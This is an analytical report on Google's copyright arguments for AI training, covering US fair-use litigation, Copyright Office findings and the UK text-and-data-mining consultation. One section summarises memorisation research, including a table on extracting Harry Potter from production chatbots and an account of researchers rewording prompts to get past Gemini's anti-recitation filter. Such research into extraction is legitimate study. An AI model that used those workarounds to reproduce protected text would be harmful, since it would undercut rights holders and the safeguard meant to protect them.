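# Google's copyright policy on AI training: fair use and text-and-data-mining advocacy worldwide

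## What Google argues about training AI on copyrighted work

Google trains its Gemini models, which run its chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine, partly on material from the public web, much of it copyrighted by others. Since 2023 the company has told governments and courts that this practice is lawful in the United States, that other countries should legalize it where it is not lawful, and that Google owes no payment for it. Authors, news publishers, record labels and picture agencies disagree.

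### The law on copying

Copyright gives the owner of a work (the rights holder) the exclusive right to reproduce it. A developer has to copy an article to train a model on it, and so needs permission unless the law excuses the copy.

In the United States, the usual defence is fair use, an open-ended doctrine that judges apply case by case. They weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it gives the copied material a new purpose or meaning. No single factor settles a case, so a developer cannot be sure that its use is fair until a court rules.

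Many other countries have no such general defence. Their legislatures list the permitted uses in advance, often including text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data to find patterns. A TDM exception specifies who may copy, for what purpose and on what conditions. The British exception covers only non-commercial research, while Japan and Singapore also allow commercial mining. Some exceptions let a rights holder opt out with a statement called a rights reservation. A company can tell roughly what such an exception allows, but the exception doesn't cover uses the legislature left out, whereas fair use can apply to technologies that nobody anticipated.

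### From tokens to "must be free"

Google set out its case most fully in a 2025 response to a British government consultation on AI and copyright. The response begins by explaining that software splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model calculates how likely they are to appear near one another and in what order. Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, that represent these relations across all the training text. A model trained on thousands of reports on central banks will predict "rates" after "interest", a pattern it did not learn from any single report. Google therefore claims that there are "no copies of content in the model itself".

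Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not facts, ideas or patterns. Google argues that if a machine copies an article only to measure patterns in it, and nobody reads the copy, the author's expression has reached no new audience. Google calls this a non-expressive use. It conceded that training may involve temporary copying "in a technical sense, but not in a normative sense", meaning that a copy exists but is not the kind that copyright law is meant to control.

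Finally, on payment, Google argued that a model needs billions of pieces of data, so no particular work is necessary to it and the value lies in "the total collection". For this reason, and because the use is non-expressive, Google concluded that training on the open web "must be free".

*A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (Google, June 2026), a white paper, sets out the company's current position. It describes training on public web data as a "transformative, non-expressive use" and compares it to an art student taking inspiration from works in a gallery. Google argues that American fair use and foreign text-and-data-mining exceptions should continue to protect such training, and that copyright enforcement should focus on whether a specific output copies an existing work, regardless of how it was made. Google accepts that technical filters can stop some copying, but does not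 want them to decide whether a new work is "too similar" to an old one. It would leave those cases to the notice-and-takedown procedures that websites already use. *AI, Copyright and the Public Good* (Williamson, 2025), a paper written for Google, takes the same view of training and outputs.

This argument has considerable merit. A journalist may read a rival's investigation and report the same facts in different words without paying, and a rule that forbade machines to extract those facts would give the rival a right over them that copyright has never given. Researchers outside Google also accept part of its technical description. Cooper and the legal scholar James Grimmelmann (2024) noted that not all learning is memorisation and that much of what these models do is generalise.

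The gallery comparison is weaker than the argument it illustrates, because copyright restricts copying pictures and has never restricted looking at them. The student makes no copy, but a training run has to. The comparison may help explain why the law should excuse that copying, but it doesn't show that the law already does. Google is more careful on this point in Britain than in America. It told the British government that the status of non-expressive uses "is not articulated clearly" in UK law, which is why it wanted a new exception.

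### What Google would owe for one newspaper article

Google thinks it can train its Gemini models on a newspaper article from an open web page without asking the newspaper or paying it. Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, copies the article, and software turns the text into tokens for training. Google does accept that developers have some duties. In its blog post *A practical approach to creative content and AI training*, it wrote that they should let sites opt out and take reasonable steps not to train in ways that circumvent paywalls.

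The newspaper now decides to opt out, so it adds an entry for Google-Extended to robots.txt, a file on its website that tells automated crawlers what they may fetch or use. Google launched this control in September 2023 to let sites refuse to help improve Gemini, including future models. The entry can cover a whole site, a group of pages or a single file. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Google (2025) stressed that the control does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search or how high it ranks.

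In Google's view, it must then respect the refusal but owes no money, because a right to say no "does not extend to a right to be paid". Google did not offer in the consultation response to remove the article from a model that had already trained on it. The entry also applies to a web address, not to the article, so a copy reposted on another site without an opt-out remains available. Google objected to requiring developers to track down such copies. Whether this amounts to real control became a central dispute in Britain.

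When a reader asks Google Search about the investigation, the AI answer above the links may draw on the newspaper's page. Fetching current pages to answer a question in this way is called grounding. The article may be the only source for the answer, whereas in training it was one item among billions. Google therefore describes grounding differently. The blog post mentioned possible "commercial partnerships" for grounding, and by June 2026 Google was running pilots with sites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI responses. It presents these as business arrangements it has chosen to explore and does not say it owes them to anyone. The law on grounding is unsettled. That same month, British regulators told Google to give publishers control over how their content appears in AI answers, according to *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers*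 (Brooker, 2026).

Finally, Google wants the newspaper's paywalled archive and expects to pay for it. Google reported deals for "access to and delivery of" specialised, non-public content, and the consultation response mentioned agreements for data feeds and digitisation.

A newspaper owns the same copyright in an investigation whether the text is on an open page or in a closed archive. Under Google's policy, the open page is free for training because Google can get the text without asking. The archive has a price, but Google is paying for access and delivery, not for permission to copy. This would give publishers a reason to restrict access to more of their work, an odd result for a policy that depends on the open web.

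### Whether a model holds copies

Google acknowledges that models sometimes reproduce what they trained on, but called this "a bug not a feature" and "an exceedingly rare occurrence". In support, it cited one experiment that produced 94 near-duplicate images in 175 million attempts.

The experiment comes from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), by Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, including Nicholas Carlini and others then at Google and DeepMind. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on 160 million pictures. They picked the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in the training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, for a total of 175 million. A strict numerical test found 94 training pictures among the results, and checking by eye raised the total to 109.

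Google's fraction mixes units by dividing 94 separate training pictures by 175 million outputs. The researchers flagged a picture only if at least ten of its 500 outputs nearly matched one another, so each of the 94 represents several near-copies. When a defendant in a lawsuit used the same denominator, Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, called it "just wrong" and gave 350,000 as the correct figure. With that denominator, the rate is about one in 3,700 rather than about one in 1.9 million.

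Even the corrected rate supports few conclusions. The sample was biased towards heavily duplicated pictures, which models memorise most, so an average picture would be memorised less often. But the team was studying privacy and wanted a lower bound that nobody could dispute, and Carlini warned that a study designed around copyright might have found much more memorisation. He wrote that the only safe inference is that models sometimes memorise training data.

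Google also left out what the same paper found about its own image model, Imagen. Nasr and colleagues tested the 1,000 most duplicated prompts and recovered 23 training images. This sample was smaller and more duplicated than the one for Stable Diffusion, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the researchers judged Imagen the worse of the two. Imagen also reproduced three of 500 unusual images, each of which appeared only once in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000. Google's response named the removal of duplicates as a safeguard, but this would not have protected those three images, which had no duplicates.

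Models have memorised far more of some books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it could produce nearly the entire text.

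Commercial products add filters and further training to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was one. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words:

| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Longest passage (words) | Safeguards bypassed with altered prompts at the start |
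|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 95.8% | 6,658 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 76.8% | 9,070 | No |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 70.3% | 6,337 | No |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 4.0% | 821 | Yes |

The Gemini run cost $2.44. Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text cut off some early attempts, and the researchers had to adjust their requests to avoid it. The table is not a ranking, because it shows the best run for each model and the settings differed between models. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama was already known to have memorised. Even so, most of their experiments yielded a tenth of a book or less. As a check, they also tried a novel published after the models were trained, which yielded nothing.

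Some published figures are too high. Another 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models including Gemini 2.5 Pro could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after additional training. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this total counts matches as short as five words, while researchers normally require about 37, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages. A capable model can produce a phrase like "two cups on the table" without having memorised anything.

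Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), a team that included members of Google Research and Google DeepMind, compared text that a model had trained on with similar text it had never seen in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. For ten-token passages, one open model reproduced the unseen text about 24% as often as the training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. But the team also found that a model can hold a passage in its weights yet be so unlikely to produce it that no realistic number of attempts would extract it. Failure to extract a text is therefore no evidence that the model lacks it, which weakens Google's case.

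Google's defence conflates how often users see copies with whether the model contains them. Its statistic about rare outputs, even if sound, would show only that users seldom see copies. As a statement about all models and all works, "no copies" is false. A narrower claim fits the evidence much better: most works leave no recoverable text in a model, and the exceptions are mostly famous or much-repeated. The text of a regional newspaper's investigation, for example, probably can't be recovered. But copyright protects each work separately, so the fact that most works can't be recovered doesn't help the owner of Harry Potter.

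The legal consequences of memorisation are less clear. Cooper and colleagues explained that a model that has memorised a substantial part of a book may itself be an infringing copy, and that courts can order infringing copies destroyed. Fair use might still excuse the copying. Their results also make it harder for authors to sue as a class, because memorisation varies so much from book to book. Cooper also distinguished reproducing text from replacing a sale, which requires that a reader can use the output instead of buying the book. Courts have begun to address these questions, and their approaches differ.

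The findings also bear on Google's request that enforcement consider only outputs. Google defines non-expressive use as use that does not communicate a work's expression for anyone to read or enjoy, but a chatbot that returns three quarters of a novel does communicate it. Google would put liability on the "bad actor" who deliberately prompts a system to infringe, and compared developers with the makers of photocopiers. But a photocopier does not already contain the novel when it is sold. Takedown procedures are also hard to apply to chatbots, because they rely on a rights holder finding an infringing file at a public address, and a chatbot generates a new answer privately for each user.

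### Whether a small value means no payment

Google's argument about money does not depend on whether a model memorises its training text. For economic support, Google quoted at some length from a 2024 working paper by Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels.

The quoted passage relies on Euler's theorem. If doubling every input to a business exactly doubles its output, then paying each input its marginal product, meaning the extra output that one more unit brings, takes up the whole value of the output. Data is different because it is non-rival: any number of models can use the same article without depleting it. Doubling the computers and engineers would therefore, in principle, double the output from the same articles. Paying computers and engineers their marginal product would then absorb all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay for data.

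This shows that marginal product cannot set the price of training data, but not that the right price is zero. Every song and novel is also non-rival, which is the standard economic reason for copyright, since without it competition would push the price of a book down to the cost of printing it. If the argument justified not paying for training data, it would also justify ending most royalties.

Similarly, even if no single work matters much to a model, the whole collection can still be very valuable. A hypothetical model worth $10 billion and trained on a billion works would not measurably change in value if any one work were removed, but it would not exist if all of them were. Google made the same point when it wrote that the entirety of the dataset "makes it useful".

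The invented figures do illustrate Google's better argument, that payment would be hard to administer. If the developer split $100 million evenly across the works, rights holders would receive ten cents per work, and finding each owner would cost far more. Google called payment "prohibitively complex" and warned that start-ups in particular would struggle to work out a sensible price.

Other industries handle tiny individual payments through collecting societies, which license many owners' works together. A radio station, for example, buys one licence for a whole catalogue instead of negotiating over each song. Google replied that this would not work for the web because the range of works and rights is too wide, the copyright status of most crawled pages is unknown, and a society cannot license a work if nobody knows who owns it. That argument holds for something like a 2009 blog comment,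 which has no society behind it and probably never will. But it is no reason to leave out owners who are easy to find, such as a newspaper that publishes under its own name on its own website.

Google has also been inconsistent about whether individual works have value. In its consultation response, Google wrote that "no single piece of content has value", so any price would depend purely on bargaining, but in its blog post it wrote that developers are "increasingly learning how to assess the usefulness of individual content". The statements are compatible if the second refers to specialised archives and grounding, the things Google pays for. Even so, the second statement suggests that the difficulty of valuing content depends partly on how much effort has gone into it.

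If prices are set by bargaining, they depend heavily on what the law allows when there is no deal. When developers need permission to train, rights holders can act together to withhold works that developers need. But if an exception allows training unless an owner objects, each owner can withdraw only its own work, and by Google's account losing any one work makes no difference to Google. Google wrote in 2026 that opt-out controls "enable markets to work". A year earlier, it had rejected "the framing of rights reservation as a licensing mechanism" and asked the British government not to require licences while a voluntary market was still developing.

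## Fair use in the United States since the 2023 Copyright Office inquiry

Whether Google must negotiate licenses for training data in the United States depends on how judges apply fair use. Google has argued for its interpretation of fair use since 2023, when the U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, began to study AI. The Office opened the study in August with a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The Office asked how developers collect works for training, when that copying is fair use, and whether developers could license the works instead. It also asked what developers should disclose about their training data and whether copyright protects a model's output. The Office received more than 10,000 comments.

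Google was one of six AI companies that told the Copyright Office that training is fair use, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023). In its comment, filed that October, Google argued that if software could learn from a book without copying it, the author would have no claim, just as an author has no claim against a person who reads the book and learns the facts in it. Google called this "knowledge harvesting" and argued that the technical need for computers to make a copy should not change the result.

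Google said that existing copyright principles were flexible enough, that courts should apply them to particular disputes, and that early legislation could do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*. The company had reason to trust the courts, which had already found fair use when Google stored copies of web pages, showed thumbnails in search results, scanned millions of library books and copied part of the Java programming interface for Android.

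### The precedents

Google took its harvest metaphor from *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. *The Nation*, a political magazine, had obtained former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed an article that quoted about 300 words from them. *Time* magazine then cancelled its agreement to pay for the first excerpt. The Court confirmed that anyone may reuse the facts in a book, which helps Google, but it ruled against *The Nation*. It agreed that copyright should increase the harvest of knowledge, but faulted the lower court for undervaluing the works that provide "the seed and substance of this harvest". The passage supports rights holders at least as well as it supports Google.

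*Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), usually called the Google Books case, is a much better precedent for the company. Google had scanned more than 20 million library books without permission so that people could search them and see a few lines around each result. The federal appeals court in New York found this to be fair use because search served a new purpose and the snippets were too short and scattered to replace a book. The ruling allowed a commercial company to copy millions of whole books, but it relied partly on how little text users could see, which makes it less helpful to the maker of a chatbot.

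Rights holders rely most on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided five months before Google filed its comment. Warhol had made a series of pictures of the musician Prince from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith because both images served the same commercial purpose, illustrating articles about Prince, and Warhol's new style and message did not outweigh that. It also said that the same copying may be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

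### The creative industries' replies

Three organisations answered the AI companies in December 2023: the Association of American Publishers; the Authors Guild, which represents writers; and the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners of all kinds.

They first disputed the claim that training uses only unprotected patterns. The Authors Guild (2023) objected that written expression consists of the very relationships between words that Google said it was measuring. It compared the companies to a plagiarist who admits to wanting the composer's notes and their order but denies any interest in the melody. The Association of American Publishers went further in its *Reply Comments* (2023), arguing that training extracts no ideas or facts at all, only the author's words and their order. It cited Google's own statement that these models are not information retrieval systems.

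The Guild is right that a model learns more than facts, since facts alone would not enable it to write a passable sonnet. The publishers overstate the point, because a model that can explain interest rates has clearly learned some facts about them. A model that learns habits of style shared by thousands of works has not necessarily taken any one author's expression, unless it has also memorised the text.

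The publishers also rejected comparisons with human learning, because only the developer makes a copy. They wrote that Congress had considered such copying when it drafted the current Copyright Act. In 1965 the head of the Copyright Office had advised that copying entire works into a computer would count as reproduction unless fair use excused it. The publishers added that if a model uses a book as a reader does, the use has the same purpose as the original, which courts have said "seriously weakens" a fair use defence.

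The Copyright Alliance made the best reply, arguing that the AI companies' analysis stopped at training and ignored what training is for. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, an appeals court approved a search engine's thumbnails because of how the search engine used them, not because of the purpose of shrinking the pictures. A thumbnail directs the user to the original, but a picture from an image generator may replace it. On this view, *Warhol* requires a court to compare the finished product with the works that went into it. That comparison is harder for a general-purpose model than the Alliance acknowledged, since the same model may write novels and correct computer code.

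Google had an answer in two California appeals cases on reverse engineering, *Sega v. Accolade* and *Sony v. Connectix*. In both, a company copied software to learn how it worked and then made a compatible product. Connectix won even though its product competed directly with Sony's PlayStation. Google likened training to this, calling it "a computational process of deconstructing existing works". The Guild replied that those rulings were specific to software, because nobody can examine a program's functional parts without copying its code, whereas anyone can read a novel. Google could respond that nobody can find statistical patterns across billions of pages without copying the pages either. The two sides disagree about whether those patterns are free for anyone to study, like the functional parts of a program, or part of what authors own.

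The Guild argued that copying a huge number of works does not excuse developers from paying for licenses. It also conceded that using some lower-value material, such as social media posts, might be fair even if using a published novel is not, a distinction missing from Google's all-or-nothing argument. Both the Guild and the publishers said that using pirated sources should count against a developer. The publishers cited Books3, a training collection with an estimated 183,000 infringing titles.

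Neither Google nor the publishers wanted Congress to rewrite fair use immediately. The publishers wrote that legislation might become necessary if courts extended the doctrine too far. They did, however, want developers to be required to keep and disclose records of what they had used.

### What the Copyright Office concluded

The U.S. Copyright Office published *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* on May 9, 2025, in response to its 2023 inquiry. The report found that developers make copies that infringe copyright unless a defence applies, and then considered each of the four fair use factors.

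On the purpose of the use, the Office agreed with Google that training a general model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative. But it treated this as a matter of degree, with models for research at one end and models that produce close substitutes for their training works at the other. The Office rejected the argument that training is non-expressive, reasoning that language models learn how authors select and arrange words. It also rejected the comparison with human learning. It said that knowingly using pirated works should weigh against a developer but not decide the case.

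The second factor, the nature of the work, favours the owners of novels and songs more than those of factual or functional texts. On the third, the amount taken, the Office accepted that developers may need to use whole works. It considered this easier to justify if developers effectively limit what a model can reproduce.

The Office disagreed most with Google on the fourth factor, market harm. It counted lost sales, lost licence fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop, and "market dilution", in which large numbers of AI-generated works could reduce demand for human works even without copying them. The Office acknowledged that the dilution theory was untested.

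The Copyright Office concluded that some uses of copyrighted works in AI training would qualify as fair use, but that making commercial use of huge numbers of works to produce competing expressive content went beyond established limits, especially where the developer had obtained the works illegally. It nevertheless recommended leaving licensing to the market for now.

The conclusions do not bind courts, and the way they were released weakened them further. The Office labelled the document a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one without substantive changes. President Trump dismissed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, less than a day before the release and Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, a day after it, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Generative AI Training May Not Qualify for the Fair Use Defense* (2025). The Office had still not issued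 a final version in July, according to HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak Copyright Office Releases Pre-Publication Version of Third Report* (2025).

Google also made its argument to the White House in March 2025, in response to a request for ideas for a national AI Action Plan. It wrote that fair use and text-and-data-mining exceptions let developers train on publicly available material without significantly affecting rights holders, and spare developers long and unpredictable negotiations with data owners. The first claim assumes, without showing, that training does little market harm. Google was more candid in the second, since avoiding negotiations is the main practical benefit of not needing permission. The plan, published that July, did not address copyright, but Trump said at its launch that AI developers could not be expected to pay for every article or book.

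### Bartz and Kadrey

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within two days of each other on whether training a language model on books is fair use. Both developers won on that question, though press summaries often called the rulings opposites.

| Issue | *Bartz v. Anthropic* (Judge Alsup) | *Kadrey v. Meta* (Judge Chhabria) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of training | "Exceedingly transformative" | "Highly transformative" |
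| Competition from AI-generated books | Not a harm that copyright prevents | Potentially decisive, but the authors offered no meaningful evidence |
| Lost fees for training licences | Do not count | Do not count |
| Pirated copies | Considered separately; keeping them in a permanent library was not fair | Considered together with the training they served |

William Alsup compared the authors' complaint about competition to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Vince Chhabria thought this a poor comparison because AI, unlike teaching schoolchildren, can let a single person generate countless books. He suggested that AI could seriously damage the market for ordinary romance and spy novels, and he predicted that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He said Meta won because the authors who sued had made the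 wrong arguments.

Chhabria's theory is appealing because the fourth factor concerns the effect on a work's market and doesn't specify how that effect must come about. But copyright has never protected a spy novelist from competition by other spy novels, and the theory would make a developer liable partly because of books that don't infringe any copyright. It also requires evidence that AI output has reduced sales of the works in the lawsuit, which may be hard to separate from everything else that affects book sales.

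Both judges refused to count lost licensing fees for AI training as harm, which helps Google more than anything else in either ruling. They reasoned that a copyright owner cannot prove harm by citing a fee that would be owed only if the use were unfair. If other courts agree, the Copyright Office's argument based on licensing markets will be much weaker.

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries and also bought and scanned printed ones. Alsup allowed the scanning but left the claims over the pirated copies for trial, and he later let the affected owners sue as a class. The law permits damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, so Anthropic could in theory have owed more than $70 billion. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

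The rulings do not bind judges in other cases, and the plaintiffs had little evidence of output that copied their books. The *Bartz* plaintiffs did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text, and in *Kadrey* an expert could extract no more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The copyright owner of a heavily memorised book, such as the first Harry Potter novel, could present a stronger case against Google.

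### The first appeal and the government's brief

The first federal appeals ruling on AI training went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

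The case differs from those against Google. Ross's product found existing court opinions and generated no text, and Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are less creative than most works in the other lawsuits. The judges specified that they were not deciding a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Even so, the result is awkward for Google's argument that training is a non-expressive use. Ross trained on the headnotes to help its software match questions with court opinions, not to show the headnotes to its customers. Google describes its own training in similar terms, but Ross still lost because its product competed with the source of the headnotes.

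Advocates read the decision according to their interests. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) states the Copyright Alliance's view in its title. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the Authors Alliance, a writers' group that favours broad fair use, criticises the decision and argues that the headnotes should have had less protection to begin with. In April, the same court had ruled the other way in a dispute that did not involve training, finding that UpCodes had made a transformative use of copyrighted technical standards (Robertson, 2026, *US 3rd Circuit fair-use opinion could benefit AI companies*). Neither ruling binds the courts in California and New York where Google is a defendant.

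The Justice Department sided with AI developers on fair use in a statement it filed in *The New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI's training of LLMs* (2026) quotes the statement at length. The department argued that a ruling against fair use would slow scientific progress and threaten national security. It also said that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences, and that the fees would mostly benefit established media outlets with large archives.

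The competition argument deserves weight, although it is an odd fit for Google, one of the few companies that could pay for licences. A licensing rule might protect Google from smaller rivals. National security is not among the four fair use factors, but the statute lets judges consider other matters. The Justice Department's brief treats licence fees as a danger, while the Copyright Office had treated the loss of those fees as a harm. The government is therefore divided, and a judge may disregard both views.

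### The cases against Google

The oldest case, *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, dates from 2023 and combines claims by authors and visual artists in federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent large classes of copyright owners. Lawyers have argued that request, but the judge had not ruled on it by October 2026, according to *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026), an item from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright lawsuits.

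Seven textbook authors asked in September to join the case and lead a group of their own. Google opposed the request as "too little, too late" and said their points about textbooks supported its view that ownership, licensing and damages need proof for each work. The court will hold a hearing on January 6, 2027. The *Bartz* settlement shows how much class status can matter, since few authors could afford to sue Google alone. Google argues against payment on the grounds that no single work has any value, and against a class on the grounds that every work needs separate examination. These arguments address different legal questions, but both reduce what Google would have to pay.

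Google and five other AI developers won a related procedural ruling in June 2026. A California judge ruled that the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers must sue each company separately, as Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split* reported.

The most serious challenge came in July 2026, when the publishers Hachette, Elsevier and Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in New York in a proposed class action (Katz, 2026, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*). They allege that Google trained Gemini without permission on works supplied to Google Books, the Play Books shop and Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers (Southern, 2026, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*). The publishers also say that Google used web scrapes containing text from pirate sites, and that Gemini competes with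 them by providing detailed summaries. They call this "one of the most prolific infringements of copyrighted materials in history", according to MediaPost's *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content To Build Gemini* (2026).

If the allegation about the three services is true, Google's usual defence of training on the open web does not cover it. A publisher that supplies a book for sale in Play Books has not put it on a public web page, and a robots.txt file would not have protected it. The Google Books ruling does not settle the matter either, because the court approved scanning for search and snippets, and after *Warhol* a new purpose needs its own justification. Copies that Google received openly from libraries and publishers are not pirated, so they would be easier to defend than the alleged pirate text. For those copies, Google could invoke Alsup's approval of training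 while avoiding the part of his ruling that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion, though the terms on which publishers supplied the books may then matter as much as fair use.

Google first asked to transfer the case to northern California, where the older class action is pending. Judge Loretta Preska heard argument on October 8 and reserved her decision, according to PayAuthors' *Judge hears argument on Google's bid to move the publishers' Gemini suit* (2026). Two similar suits against Meta had recently been transferred there. The publishers in one of them have since asked for the case to be assigned to Judge Chhabria and say that Meta agrees, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers ask that their transferred suit against Meta be assigned to Judge* (2026). A transfer would also change which appeals court reviews the Google case. The appeals court for New York decided Google Books, while the one for California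 decided the reverse-engineering cases that Google relied on in 2023.

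## The United Kingdom's proposed exception for text and data mining

British law has no open-ended fair use defence, so Google can't make the argument it makes in American courts. Google has asked the British government for a new exception instead.

Britain already has an exception for text and data mining, added to its main copyright statute in 2014 as section 29A. Anyone with lawful access to a work, for example through a subscription, may copy it for "computational analysis". The analysis must be for non-commercial research, and the researcher must acknowledge the source where practicable. A university team can run software over thousands of journal articles to look for links between genes and diseases, but a company building a product needs the owners' permission. The Intellectual Property Office's official guide, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), lists this kind of mining among the limited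 uses that need no permission.

Some developers also rely on section 28A, which covers temporary copies such as those a web browser makes to display a page. The copy must be transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no economic significance of its own. Its only purpose must be to transmit the work over a network or to enable a lawful use. Training data that a company stores and reuses would probably fail several of these tests.

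### The four options and Google's request

From December 2024 to February 2025, the government consulted on changing the law. It offered four options and said it preferred option 3. The shares below come from the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Option | Effect | Google's view | Share of responses in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Leaves the law too unclear | 10% |
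| 1 | Licences required in all cases, with disclosure of training data | Would make Britain much less competitive | 81% |
| 2 | Mining allowed for any purpose, with no opt-out | The most competitive option | Lowest of the four |
| 3 | Mining allowed for any purpose unless the owner opts out, with disclosure of training data | A "minor improvement" that needs amending | 3% |

Options 2 and 3 would have applied only to works that the developer could lawfully access. They would have allowed copying for analysis but not publishing the copies.

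Although Google called option 2 the most competitive, it accepted that rights holders should have "choice and control" and recommended an amended option 3. This would keep Britain's non-commercial exception, allow mining for any purpose unless rights holders opted out, and add an exception for commercial research. OpenAI and Anthropic both argued for option 2, so Google's request was more moderate, at least on its face.

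Google listed the commercial research exception separately from the exception with an opt-out, but did not define research or say whether copyright owners could opt out of the research exception too. If they could not, a developer might describe training a new model as research and then sell the model. RELX, a journal publisher, had a similar worry about the existing exception in section 29A. It asked for guidance stating that anyone who trains a model under that section must obtain licences before commercialising the model.

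Google opposed compulsory licensing, mainly for the reasons it gives for not paying to train on the open web. It also objected to a part of option 1 that would have required models trained abroad to comply with British copyright rules before developers could offer them in Britain. Google warned that developers might withhold new models from British users, and the UK Government later accepted that this could happen.

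### Why Google wants an exception

Google maintains that non-expressive use lies outside copyright. If so, training should not need an exception. Google responded that British law is unclear on this point and that companies need legal certainty before making large investments.

This is a sensible commercial reason. Few companies would build a training centre in Britain relying on a legal theory that no British court had accepted, and legislatures sometimes confirm that something is lawful to remove doubt. But option 1 would also have provided certainty. Google wanted certainty that it could train without a licence, and unless the law already allows this, Google was asking for a change in the law.

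The existing law gives Google little support. The UK Government wrote that downloading a dataset in Britain makes copies, and that this infringes copyright unless a licence or a specific exception covers it. Section 29A permits mining only for non-commercial research, which suggests that Parliament thought mining needed permission, since it would otherwise have had little reason to create such a limited exception.

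Elsewhere in the consultation response, Google wrote that web publishers have rights under British law "to prohibit or authorise" the use of their content for training. Google was arguing that opt-outs work and that no right to payment follows from them. But the statement is hard to reconcile with its claim that training falls outside owners' rights altogether, because publishers can have a right to prohibit or authorise training only if copyright controls that use.

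### Whether creators can opt out

Google's preferred exception would work only if owners could refuse to have their content mined. Google told the House of Commons science committee in April 2025 that website owners understand robots.txt and use it effectively. It cited the government's own statement that more than half of news publishers block the main AI crawlers, and a Reuters Institute study that found that nearly a quarter blocked Google's. Google also corrected the government's objection that robots.txt can be applied only to whole sites.

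Most of this evidence concerns news publishers, which run their own websites and employ people to maintain them. Robots.txt gives control to whoever runs a website, who is often not the copyright owner. An illustrator who posts drawings on a social media platform cannot edit its robots.txt file. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a UK Government impact assessment, noted that the platform may also strip out the data that identifies the artist. A songwriter has the same problem when fans upload a recording. Some creators also do not know that the controls exist or lack the skills to use them.

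Rights holders therefore wanted an opt-out to follow the work. The Alliance for IP, which represents copyright industries, said a reservation should apply "irrespective of when, where and how" someone copies the work. A central register that every developer had to check could do this. But a song may have several owners who disagree, and a developer may already have trained on it when one of them registers an objection. OpenAI told the government that it would have to review its data before every new training run, and then remove works and retrain. Google objected to tracking down copies on other sites because developers can't tell whether a copy has a licence.

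Google is right that developers cannot reliably identify every copyright owner, but they can compare files with a list of registered works, much as they already compare files to remove duplicates. Matching would miss altered copies and cost money, but it would protect some works that robots.txt can't.

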